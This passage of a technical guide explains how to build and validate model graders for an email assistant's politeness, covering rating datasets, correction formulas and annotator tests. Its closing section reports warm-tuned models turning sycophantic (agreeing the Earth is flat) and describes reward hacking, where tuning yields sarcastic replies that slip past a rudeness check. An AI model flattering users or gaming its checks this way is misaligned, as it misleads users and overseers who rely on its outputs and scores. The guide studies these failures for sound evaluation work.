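Negative politeness protects the recipient's freedom, mostly through apology, hedging and deference. The indirect reply leaves the recipient to work out that the answer is no, so it may pass a check for politeness but fail a separate check that it declines the meeting.

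According to the theory, the best strategy depends on who has power over whom, how well the two people know each other and how much the speaker is asking of the other person, so the strategies don't form a scale from rude to polite. Between two colleagues who share a desk, the direct refusal may be polite and the deferential one may sound sarcastic. A grader that sees only the reply can't tell what the relationship is or how much is being asked.

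### From slider ratings to two labels

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, built the Stanford Politeness Corpus, a set of nearly 11,000 requests with politeness ratings. They produced its labels as follows:

1. They collected requests that Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had written to one another. Each had two sentences, the second of them a question.
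2. Five crowd workers living in the United States rated each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", as if a co-worker had emailed it.
3. To correct for strict and lenient raters, the researchers subtracted each rater's average from the score and divided the result by that rater's standard deviation. A score of 70 becomes +1 for a rater with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, but 0 for a rater with an average of 70.
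4. They averaged the five corrected scores and sorted the requests. The top quarter became "polite" and the bottom quarter "impolite", while the middle half got no label.

The third step discards the absolute level of politeness. A request in the bottom quarter is less polite than most of the others, but it isn't necessarily rude. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) uses the same quarters to test word lists and still labels the bottom one "rude".

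The fourth step discards half the requests. The next table shows why, by giving the share of requests for which all five raters moved the slider to the same side of the centre.

| | Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 62% | 8% | 3% | 51% |
| Stack Exchange | 37% | 4% | 6% | 46% |

Five people tossing coins would all agree about 6% of the time, and the raters were unanimous on the middling requests about that often. This is partly automatic, because a request that divides the raters gets an average near zero and lands in the middle. But such requests still need a verdict when they appear in a product. The hard cases for a developer are slightly curt replies, since a developer can usually spot an insult without help.

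Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained a classifier on the most polite and least polite quarters of the requests, using individual words and 20 features drawn mostly from the theory, such as thanks, apologies and hedges. On Wikipedia requests, the classifier matched the label 83.8% of the time, and the averaged scores of three new human raters matched it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers trained the classifier on Wikipedia and tested it on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, compared with 80.9% for people and 50% for guessing. The researchers call the classifier effective across domains, which seems generous given how much its accuracy fell between two websites where people write similar requests in English. Refusals from an email assistant differ even more from the training data.

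The ratings show why lists of polite words work badly. Requests with "please" in the middle, as in "Could you please say more", scored 0.49 on average, where 0 is typical and the standard deviation is 0.7. Requests that began with "Please" scored −0.30, probably because the word then tends to introduce an order. Requests with "could you" or "would you" scored 0.47, against 0.09 for "can you" or "will you". Requests that expressed thanks had the highest average, 0.87.

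Applying the classifier to many more requests also gave some support to the theory's claim about power. Wikipedia editors became less polite after winning election as administrators, and candidates who lost became more polite.

### Raters with different backgrounds

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, kept the middling cases and recorded who gave each rating. Their dataset, POPQUORN, includes 3,718 emails: 1,372 originals from the Enron collection and 2,346 versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite at work. A sample of 506 people, chosen to match the US population by sex, age and race, rated the emails from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"), as if a colleague had sent them. Each email received 6.7 ratings on average.

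Pei and Jurgens report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 for both their eight-rater pilot and their full data, which indicates modest agreement on individual emails. The exact match is a little surprising, since alpha in their parallel study of offensive comments was 0.35 in the pilot and 0.29 in the full data.

On average, though, raters scored the rewritten emails higher, at 3.6 compared with 2.8 for the originals. People had added thanks, greetings and positive words as well as "please", which made the emails 26% longer. A grader that checks for conciseness may count a greeting as padding, so a developer who checks both properties should say in the conciseness criterion that ordinary courtesies are allowed.

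The next table gives some of the differences between groups of raters, after adjustment for the email and the other characteristics.

| Raters | Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| Aged 25–29 | Aged 18–25 | +0.29 |
| Aged 30–34 | Aged 18–25 | +0.08 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |
| College degree | High school diploma | −0.15 |
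| Women | Men | −0.04 |

If these estimated differences can be added together, a Black rater in their early fifties with a high school diploma would score an email about 0.6 points higher than an Asian rater aged 18 to 25 with a college degree. For comparison, rewriting the emails raised the average score by 0.8 points.

Pei and Jurgens treat the differences as valid judgements rather than mistakes. That is a reasonable view of politeness, but the size of the differences is less certain than it looks. Their statistical model adjusts for the email but not for the individual rater, and each person rated about 50 emails, so a few strict raters could lower the average for a whole group. The effect of age drops from 0.29 to 0.08 and rises again with no clear trend, which looks more like the habits of particular raters than a change that comes with age.

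### Whose ratings models resemble

If groups of people rate politeness differently, a model grader may be closer to some groups than to others. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings of the POPQUORN emails with 11,151 of the human ratings, adjusting for individual raters. Both models' scores were about 0.15 points further from Black raters' scores than from White raters'. Age and gender made no clear difference. The models' scores also seemed to be 0.34 to 0.57 points closer to those of people with more education than to those of people without a high school diploma, but people without a diploma gave only 76 of the ratings.

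The models' scale may have contributed to the racial gap. The highest rating human raters could give was "very polite", which counted as a 5. The models could also answer "extremely polite", so their "very polite" counted as a 4. This could have made the models' scores too low and moved them away from the ratings of any group that tends to rate high, as Black raters did in Pei and Jurgens' analysis.

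A second study, *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), found less to worry about. It tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same emails and on three sets of offensive or toxic comments. The estimated probability that a model agreed with a rater was between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. On the emails, the models agreed slightly more with White and college-educated raters, but on one set of comments the pattern was reversed. Disagreement among the human raters predicted a model's agreement far better than race, gender or education did. Some of that effect is unavoidable, since a single score can't match every rater when they gave different scores.

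Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. But their method could have hidden such a problem on the emails, because they combined all non-White raters into one group. In POPQUORN, Black raters gave higher scores than White raters and Asian raters gave lower ones, so differences from the models could cancel out. Both studies still point to a small average effect, and both used models from 2024. For any single email, ordinary disagreement between raters probably causes more error than the model's lean towards one group, but the lean matters more over thousands of emails because it doesn't average out.

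One possible remedy is to tell the grader whom to imitate. When Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o a rater's gender, race, age, occupation and education, its politeness scores changed by 0.25 points on average. Irrelevant details, such as height, star sign and house number, also changed the models' scores, sometimes by more. The researchers compared these scores with the models' earlier ones, not with those of the people described, so the changes don't show that the models came closer to anyone's view.

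### Recognising indirect criticism

A grader can also go wrong because it doesn't know what the speaker meant. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, tested whether GPT Luna 5.6 could recognise Brown and Levinson's four strategies. They took 13 statements from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the opposing side, and had another model rewrite each statement in all four ways. Two of the researchers labelled the 52 results without knowing the intended strategy, and they agreed on 43. The researchers gave the grader the statement, the speaker and the phase of the game. It first named what the speaker was doing, such as accusing someone, and then chose the strategy. They ran it three times on each item and took the majority answer.

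They also tested the grader on 135 pieces of feedback about performances such as a recital or a presentation. The feedback came from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025). The table shows how many items of each kind the grader recognised.

| Human label | Game statements | Feedback on performances |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12 of 12 | 31 of 31 |
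| Friendly | 11 of 12 | 32 of 45 |
| Deferential | 10 of 10 | 31 of 45 |
| Indirect | 6 of 9 | 1 of 14 |
| All | 39 of 43 (91%) | 95 of 135 (70%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The 91% figure leaves out the nine statements on which the researchers disagreed, much as the Stanford labels leave out the middling requests. Across all 52 statements, the grader agreed with one researcher 42 times and with the other 43 times. That is still a good result, because the researchers agreed with each other only 43 times.

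Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the two datasets to how people labelled the feedback. The labellers knew the speaker's private opinion, but the grader had only the words. "It was interesting" is an indirect criticism if the speaker privately rated the performance 0 out of 3, but without that rating it could equally be a plain comment. Adding the private rating to the grader's prompt would be a simple test of this explanation, but the paper doesn't report one.

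The explanation is plausible for the indirect remarks, but it covers only 13 of the 40 errors. In 21 others, the grader called a friendly or deferential remark direct. Some labels are also questionable. The remarks labelled indirect include "It was not good", which most readers would surely call direct. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the labels, and people then checked and corrected them.

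In total, the grader classified 63 pieces of feedback as direct, and 31 of those classifications matched the labels. A check that used the grader to fail every direct remark would therefore have a precision of 49% on this material. Recognising a strategy is also a different task from deciding whether a reply is polite enough, since a direct reply can be polite and a friendly one can be patronising.

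A grader needs to know the speaker's private opinion to check whether a remark like "It was interesting" gets the criticism across, but not to judge how polite the remark will seem, because the recipient doesn't know that opinion either. The two properties can easily conflict. When both researchers judged the 13 indirect rewrites of game statements, they agreed that only one kept the original meaning.

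### When models hedge their praise

Models and people don't use the same strategies in the same situations. Zhao and Hawkins asked 156 people and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, to write feedback on performances. Each scenario gave the speaker's private rating, from 0 to 3 hearts, and most also gave a goal: to be informative, kind or both. People and models became friendlier as the rating rose, but people hedged less when the performance was good, while models kept hedging.

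Other people then compared the human and model responses without being told which was which, and chose the model's 66% of the time. Their preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain this preference, because the mix of strategies was not clearly different between the preferred and rejected responses.

They warn that a recipient may take hedged praise as criticism. Their experiment can't show whether this happens, because the people choosing between responses had read the speaker's private rating and were not receiving the feedback themselves. An easy test would be to show recipients only the feedback and ask them to guess the rating.

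A developer should be wary of a grader that treats every hedge as a sign of politeness. "I think your talk was perhaps quite good" contains three hedges, but it would disappoint most speakers. For praise, a better criterion is whether the recipient would believe that the sender liked the work.

### Putting the reader in the criterion

The ratings in the Stanford corpus and POPQUORN come from people in the United States reading English, so they are weak evidence of how readers elsewhere would judge an email. Brown and Levinson (1978) based their model in *Universals in language usage* on three unrelated languages and proposed it as universal, but other scholars dispute how well it fits some cultures. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues point out that even in English, readers don't always take indirectness as polite.

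Some languages also require choices that English doesn't. A German email must address its reader as either the familiar "du" or the formal "Sie", and the wrong choice can offend even if the rest of the email is polite. Both words become "you" in English, so a grader that works from a translation can't detect the mistake. Good results on English emails are therefore no evidence that the same grader works in German or Japanese. The developer needs labels for each language from people who use it in the setting where the assistant will write.

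A single politeness score still has some uses with a mixed audience. It can catch open insults and show that a new version of an assistant is much ruder than the last. But no single pass mark works for every reader, because readers disagree about the replies that score near it. If the POPQUORN estimates are right, an email that averages 3.4 with readers aged 18 to 25 would average 3.7 with readers in their early fifties, so with a pass mark of 3.5 it would pass only with the older group.

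The property therefore has to specify the audience. The criterion could be "A customer who has never met the sender would not find this refusal curt or dismissive" instead of "The reply is polite." The grader should receive the customer's email along with the reply, and customers should label the sample the developer uses to test the grader. Naming the customer in the prompt is not enough by itself, since star signs and house numbers changed the scores. If the assistant also writes to close colleagues, it needs a second criterion for them. "No, I can't meet next week" may fail the first criterion and pass the second.

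## Validating a grader and correcting its scores

A developer can use labels from the right readers to measure a grader's mistakes before relying on its verdicts. The developer can also use them to correct the grader's reported failure rate, which can be badly wrong even when most of the verdicts are right.

### Labels kept back for the final test

A developer could validate a model grader that checks replies for rudeness as follows:

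1. Draw a random sample of the assistant's real replies.
2. Have at least two people label each reply without seeing the grader's verdict, which might sway them.
3. Split the labelled replies at random into a working half and a test half, and put the test half away.
4. Run the grader on the working half and read every reply on which it disagrees with the people. The grader may be wrong, a label may be wrong, or the criterion may be unclear.
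5. Revise the criterion and repeat step 4 until the results stop improving. If the revision changes what counts as rude, people have to relabel both halves.
6. Run the final version once on the test half and report that result.

The test half is necessary because anyone who tries many wordings will find one that scores well by chance. Suppose 20 wordings are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors. On 100 labelled replies, the best will typically score about 91%, but it will still be right only 85% of the time on new replies. A developer who revises the criterion after seeing the test result needs new labelled replies for the next test.

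The result should include both error rates, since a single accuracy figure can hide a large difference. Dev and colleagues altered records of AI agents at work so that 16 broke a rule and 16 followed it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and passed 15 of the 16 good records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but passed only 12 good records. Both were right on 26 of 32, but a developer worried about missed violations would much prefer Gemini. (EvalGen's alignment score also merges the two error rates, so it can't replace them here.)

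Coverage is harder to measure than the false failure rate when failures are rare. If 5% of replies are rude, a random sample of 200 contains about ten rude ones. A grader that catches nine of those ten could have a true coverage of anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Looking for more rude replies among those the grader failed doesn't help, because none of them can be a missed failure. A model can rewrite polite replies as rude ones, but a person has to check the results. In Dev and colleagues' test, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records meant to break a rule. Invented failures may also be more blatant than real ones, so it is safer to report them separately.

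### When most replies are good

Suppose the assistant writes 2,000 replies, of which 100 are rude. The grader catches 90% of the rude replies and wrongly fails 5% of the others.

| | Grader fails it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not rude | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Precision falls when failures are rare, as in the earlier example of an improving assistant. Here it is 90 out of 185, or 49%. The apparent failure rate is 185 out of 2,000, or 9.25%, nearly double the true 5%. These problems are not visible in the grader's accuracy. It is right on 94.75% of the replies, but a useless grader that passed everything would be right on 95%.

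The grader's error also makes improvements look smaller. If a new prompt halves the true share of rude replies from 5% to 2.5%, the measured share falls only from 9.25% to 7.1%.

False failures outnumber missed failures here because there are 19 times as many polite replies as rude ones. With the same grader, the two kinds of error would cancel out if a third of the replies were rude. If more than a third were rude, the grader would report too few failures.

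### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *C* the grader's coverage and *F* its false failure rate. The apparent rate *a* is made up of rude replies caught and good replies wrongly failed:

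a = r × C + (1 − r) × F = F + r × (C − F)

Solving for *r* gives the correction:

r = (a − F) / (C − F)

For the 2,000 replies, this recovers the true rate:

(0.0925 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.05

(Lee and colleagues write the formula for the pass rate, and their "sensitivity" is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, not the coverage.)

The developer can only estimate *C* and *F*. Someone who labels 100 polite replies could easily find three false failures or seven when the true rate is 5%. An estimate of 3% for *F* gives a corrected rate of 7.2%, and an estimate of 7% gives 2.7%. An estimate of 10% gives a rate below zero, which the developer would have to report as zero.

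Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[a(1 − a)/n + r² × C(1 − C)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × F(1 − F)/m₂] / (C − F)²

Here *n* is the number of replies the grader checked, *m₁* the number of rude replies that people labelled and *m₂* the number of polite replies they labelled. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. If the developer knew the error rates exactly, the interval would run from 3.5% to 6.5%. When the error rates are estimated from 100 labelled rude replies and 100 labelled polite ones, it runs from 0% to 10%.

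Nearly all of the interval's extra width comes from uncertainty in the false failure rate, so labels on polite replies are more valuable than labels on rude ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels. For this grader it works out to about 25 rude replies and 175 polite ones, which narrows the interval to between 1% and 9%.

The corrected intervals are reliable but often wide. Lee and colleagues tested them on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often people preferred each of six older models. GPT-4.1-mini was the grader. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

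If people labelled 200 random replies and nobody ran the grader, the interval would be 2% to 8%, which is narrower than with the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a grader is right 95% of the time on both good and bad outputs and checks an unlimited number of them. Even then, it gives a more precise rate than the same number of human labels alone only when the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they considered was accurate enough to give a more precise rate than human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

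### Prediction-powered inference

The developer doesn't have to choose between the grader and the human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to combine them, in which the labelled sample shows how far off the grader's rate is. For a failure rate, the estimate is:

human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the rest − grader's rate in the sample)

In the original method, the weight λ is 1. Suppose people label a random 200 of the 2,000 replies and find 12 rude ones, or 6%. The grader fails 20 of those 200, or 10%, and 165 of the other 1,800, or 9.17%. The sample seems to contain slightly more rude replies than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate to 6% + (9.17% − 10%) = 5.17%.

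A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing the weight λ from the data. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the best weight shrinks towards zero as the grader gets closer to guessing, so the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone. For the grader in the example, the best weight is about 0.43, which gives 5.64%.

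The table compares the methods when people label 200 replies and the estimate comes out at 5%. The intervals are approximate.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 rude and 100 polite replies | 0% to 10% |
| Rogan-Gladen, 25 rude and 175 polite replies | 1% to 9% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1.6% to 8.4% |
| Human labels alone | 2% to 8% |
| PPI++, λ = 0.43 | 2.6% to 7.4% |

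With PPI++, the 200 labels give an estimate about as precise as 315 labels would without the grader. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels a developer needs to reach a desired precision.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because the labelled sample may be out of date. Suppose it comes from an earlier version of the assistant, when 20% of replies were rude. The grader would have failed 22% of those replies, so prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would estimate the new rate as 20% + (9.25% − 22%) = 7.25%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5%, because it uses only the grader's error rates, which this example assumes are the same for both versions.

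Fiedler shows that correcting a grader's scores can make a comparison between two models worse if the grader's error rates differ between them. He had graders mark two models' answers to biology exam questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

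The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, the difference *C* − *F* in the formula above. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the estimated rates. PPI++ with separate labels for each model did put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still did not contain the true difference.

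Checking J beforehand would have exposed the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J between them could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind in mathematics, with an interval that excluded zero.

A new prompt can change the style of an email assistant's replies, which can change the grader's error rates, so a developer comparing two versions of the assistant should label a fresh random sample from each and use PPI++. Fiedler also recommends that reports state how many labels there were, which outputs they came from and how uncertain the error rates are.

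### Measuring the grader against several people

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. When people disagree, a developer can take the majority verdict, but even a careful person would not match it every time. A kappa of 0.6 between the grader and the majority could be poor on one property and as high as any person's on another.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the grader with individual people instead:

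1. At least three people and the grader label the same 50 to 100 outputs.
2. The developer sets one person aside. For each output, the developer checks who agrees more with the remaining people, the grader or the person set aside.
3. The grader's score is the share of outputs on which it does at least as well as the person. The person's score is the share on which they do at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
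4. The grader beats that person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus an allowance, which reflects the grader's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues allow 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
5. The developer repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose Ana and Ben pass a reply, Cleo fails it, and the grader passes it. If we set Cleo aside and compare her verdict and the grader's with those of Ana and Ben, the grader agrees with both and Cleo agrees with neither, so the grader does better. If we set Ana aside instead, she and the grader both agree with Ben and disagree with Cleo, so they tie.

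Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results differed between properties of the same text. Most models passed on the coherence and relevance of summaries but failed on their fluency and their consistency with the source. Including examples in the prompt sometimes helped a lot. On summaries overall, GPT-4o mini beat none of the raters when the prompt had no examples, but beat 77% of them on average when it had four.

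The basic test has a serious weakness when failures are rare. If 5% of replies are rude, and three people each catch 90% of those and wrongly fail 5% of the rest, independently of one another, a grader that passes every reply would score 96.3%, compared with 95.7% for each person, and would easily pass the test. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced labels, which a developer checking for rudeness would need.

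A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), also avoids this problem. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the grader's verdict and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance. The grader passes if the replacement doesn't increase disagreement by more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. For the three people above, the grader that passes every output would lower alpha from about 0.41 to 0.18, so it would fail. The test also works when different people label different outputs, as crowd workers usually do.

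Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35.3% of the combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step reasoning, and in 47.3% when each could use its best prompt. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because Omar and colleagues used the same labels to choose the best prompt and to decide whether the model passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. Every model passed when grading the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed when grading how persuasive a text was.

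About 100 outputs were often enough for the test, though yes-or-no labels require more. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because a grader that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree. One image dataset had correct labels to check the results against. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

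Passing either test means the grader is roughly as good as one typical rater. That is a low standard if typical raters miss most factual errors in confident text, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study did.

### Replies that could go either way

A person can see good reasons for both verdicts on some outputs, such as "No, I can't meet next week" when they don't know who will receive it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that forcing people to choose one verdict in such cases can lead developers to select the wrong grader.

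Suppose that out of 100 replies, 70 are clearly polite, 10 are clearly rude and 20 could be either. When people have to choose between pass and fail, they pass those 20. Grader A fails all 20 and gets everything else right. Grader B passes the 20 but also passes 5 of the clearly rude replies. Grader A agrees with the human labels on 80 replies and Grader B on 95. But if the developer wants to keep doubtful replies away from customers, Grader A is right on all 100 and Grader B on only 75.

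The remedy is to let people mark every verdict they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "could be either". The developer can then decide how to handle the doubtful replies. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per output with such an option was as useful for choosing a grader as three ratings without it.

In a study of 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, graders chosen by forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than graders chosen by the study's own method. On a toxic-comment task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the forced-choice labels, while Mistral Small, the best grader according to the study, came second to last.

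The toxicity result depends on an assumption about which other verdicts people would have accepted, because the dataset contained only forced choices. In one analysis with five models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the best grader if up to 20% of people who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". At 30%, Mistral Small became the best. The ranking can therefore change, but a developer has to collect the extra verdicts to learn whether it does.

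### Combining the verdicts

False failures add up when an output has to pass several checks. Ten independent checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs together reject 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of them. To keep the total at 5%, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of good outputs.

Lowering the pass mark reduces false failures but lets many more faulty outputs pass. The table shows what happens if each check also catches 90% of the faults it looks for.

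| Rule | Good outputs that fail | Outputs with one fault that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass all ten checks | 40% | 94% |
| May fail one check | 9% | 34% |

An output with a single real fault now usually passes, because the rule allows one failed check. An output with a serious fault can also pass under a weighted score. Anthropic mentions a hybrid of the two methods. For the email assistant, the meeting date and the absence of insults could be compulsory, while the greeting and sign-off count towards a score.

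Checks are rarely independent in practice, so the developer should treat the whole set as one grader and measure its coverage and false failure rate on the labelled sample. The corrections described above then apply to the combined verdict.

### Repeated trials

An assistant may reply politely to an email on one run and rudely to the same email on the next. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. With a 75% chance of success on each attempt, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Pass@3 is relevant if a user picks the best of three drafts, and pass^3 if every reply goes straight to a customer.

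An average pass rate doesn't show which emails an assistant fails on. An assistant with a 75% average may succeed three times out of four on every email, or always succeed on three quarters of them and never on the rest. In the second case, pass^3 is 75%, and the developer should look for what the failing emails have in common. Dobslaw and colleagues examined six open-source testing frameworks, including Promptfoo and DeepEval, and found that none had an explicit way to combine several runs of the same input.

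Grading errors distort the strict measure most. If an assistant always writes acceptable replies but the grader wrongly fails a random 5% of them, the assistant will appear to pass all ten runs only about 60% of the time. The same error rate is a problem for regression tests, which check that an assistant can still do what it did before. Anthropic says these should pass nearly 100% of the time, which is impossible with such a grader.

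Running the same emails again adds less information about the average pass rate than running new ones. If results for the same email have a correlation of 0.5, five runs on each of 100 emails give about as much information as single runs on 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 167 emails.

### Dividing the work by cost

Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, then with models, and using people sparingly, but doesn't specify how much people should read. That amount depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

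In the example with 2,000 replies, suppose a person charges 50 cents to read one. Reading the 185 failed replies would cost $92.50 and recover 95 good ones, or 97 cents each. If the assistant can write a new reply for a cent, discarding all 185 and writing new ones is cheaper. Reading the 1,815 replies that passed would cost $907.50 and find at most ten rude ones, or about $91 each. That may be worthwhile when a missed failure could reveal a patient's name in a summary, but probably not when it is a slightly curt email.

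Reading 200 randomly chosen replies costs $100. The sample will contain few rude replies, but it shows how common they are and whether the grader still works. The developer should repeat this check after changing the assistant, the grader or the criterion.

The $91 estimate depends on the share of rude replies the grader catches, which a small sample measures imprecisely. Catching nine out of ten in the sample is still consistent with a true rate of only 56%. At that rate, 44 rude replies would pass, and finding each one would cost about $21. A developer willing to pay $50 to stop a rude reply therefore can't tell from that sample whether people should read everything, and needs more labelled rude replies.

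## What happens when a system is tuned to pass the checks

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to make its programming assistant, Claude Code, more concise and made it worse at programming. The assistant's newest model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and limited the text between tool calls (steps such as editing a file or running a command) to 25 words.

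Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the limit went live on April 16. While investigating earlier complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. The complaints don't show how much harm the limit did, because they began in March, after other changes.

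A length check alone would have favoured the new prompt. The missing text was probably useful, since Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. Tests can also easily miss a drop this small. If an assistant solves 80% of tasks and a change lowers that to 77%, a developer needs roughly 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer needs fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

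### Warmer models make more mistakes

Tuning a model's tone can do similar harm. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote models' responses from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and asked them factual and medical questions with known answers. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models'.

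| Question | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 7.4 |
| The user also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user also states a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so these increases are large. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for plain questions is below that range. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees.

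Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Training three of the models on cold, direct responses didn't cause a similar loss of accuracy, so the training process alone can't explain the loss. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that telling two models to be warm, instead of training them to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

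### Why selection makes an accurate check fail

In both cases, the outputs gained the intended property and lost another. Tuning can also make the check less accurate. In a set of 2,000 replies, the grader in the previous section caught 90 of the 100 rude ones. Suppose those 90 were openly rude and the 10 it missed were sarcastic. Suppose the developer then tunes the assistant to pass this check.

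| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Openly rude replies, all caught | 90 | 2 |
| Sarcastic replies, all missed | 10 | 70 |
| Coverage | 90% | 3% |

The grader now catches 2 rude replies instead of 90, but the assistant still writes 72, so the drop in caught replies overstates the improvement. Tuning favours any reply that passes, and a sarcastic reply passes as easily as a polite one. The grader has not changed, but its 90% coverage applied to a mixture of faults that the assistant no longer produces.

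Random grading errors do less damage than systematic ones. If an assistant writes 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high, because luck helped the draft win. If quality and random error both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead over the average draft is luck and the rest is real. When errors are systematic, the winner can be worse than the average draft, because choosing by score favors whatever the grader overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *RubricArmor* defines, following earlier work, as raising an imperfect score in a way that lowers the true objective.

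### From a checklist to a reward

Developers also use checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, receives a score for each, called a reward, and becomes more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as follows:

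1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, read a user's instruction and several responses of varying quality. It listed the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100.
2. The smaller model wrote two responses to the instruction.
3. The larger model scored each response on each question from 0 to 100, 25 times, and a program averaged the scores. Where code could check the answer exactly, a program also gave 0 or 100, and the final score was the average of the two.
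4. A weighted average of these scores gave each response its total.
5. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained the smaller model to favour the response with the higher total.

One instruction asks for a sentence with the word "dense". Its checklist asks whether the word appears (weight 100) and whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75). If a response scores 98 on the first question and 90 on the second, its total is:

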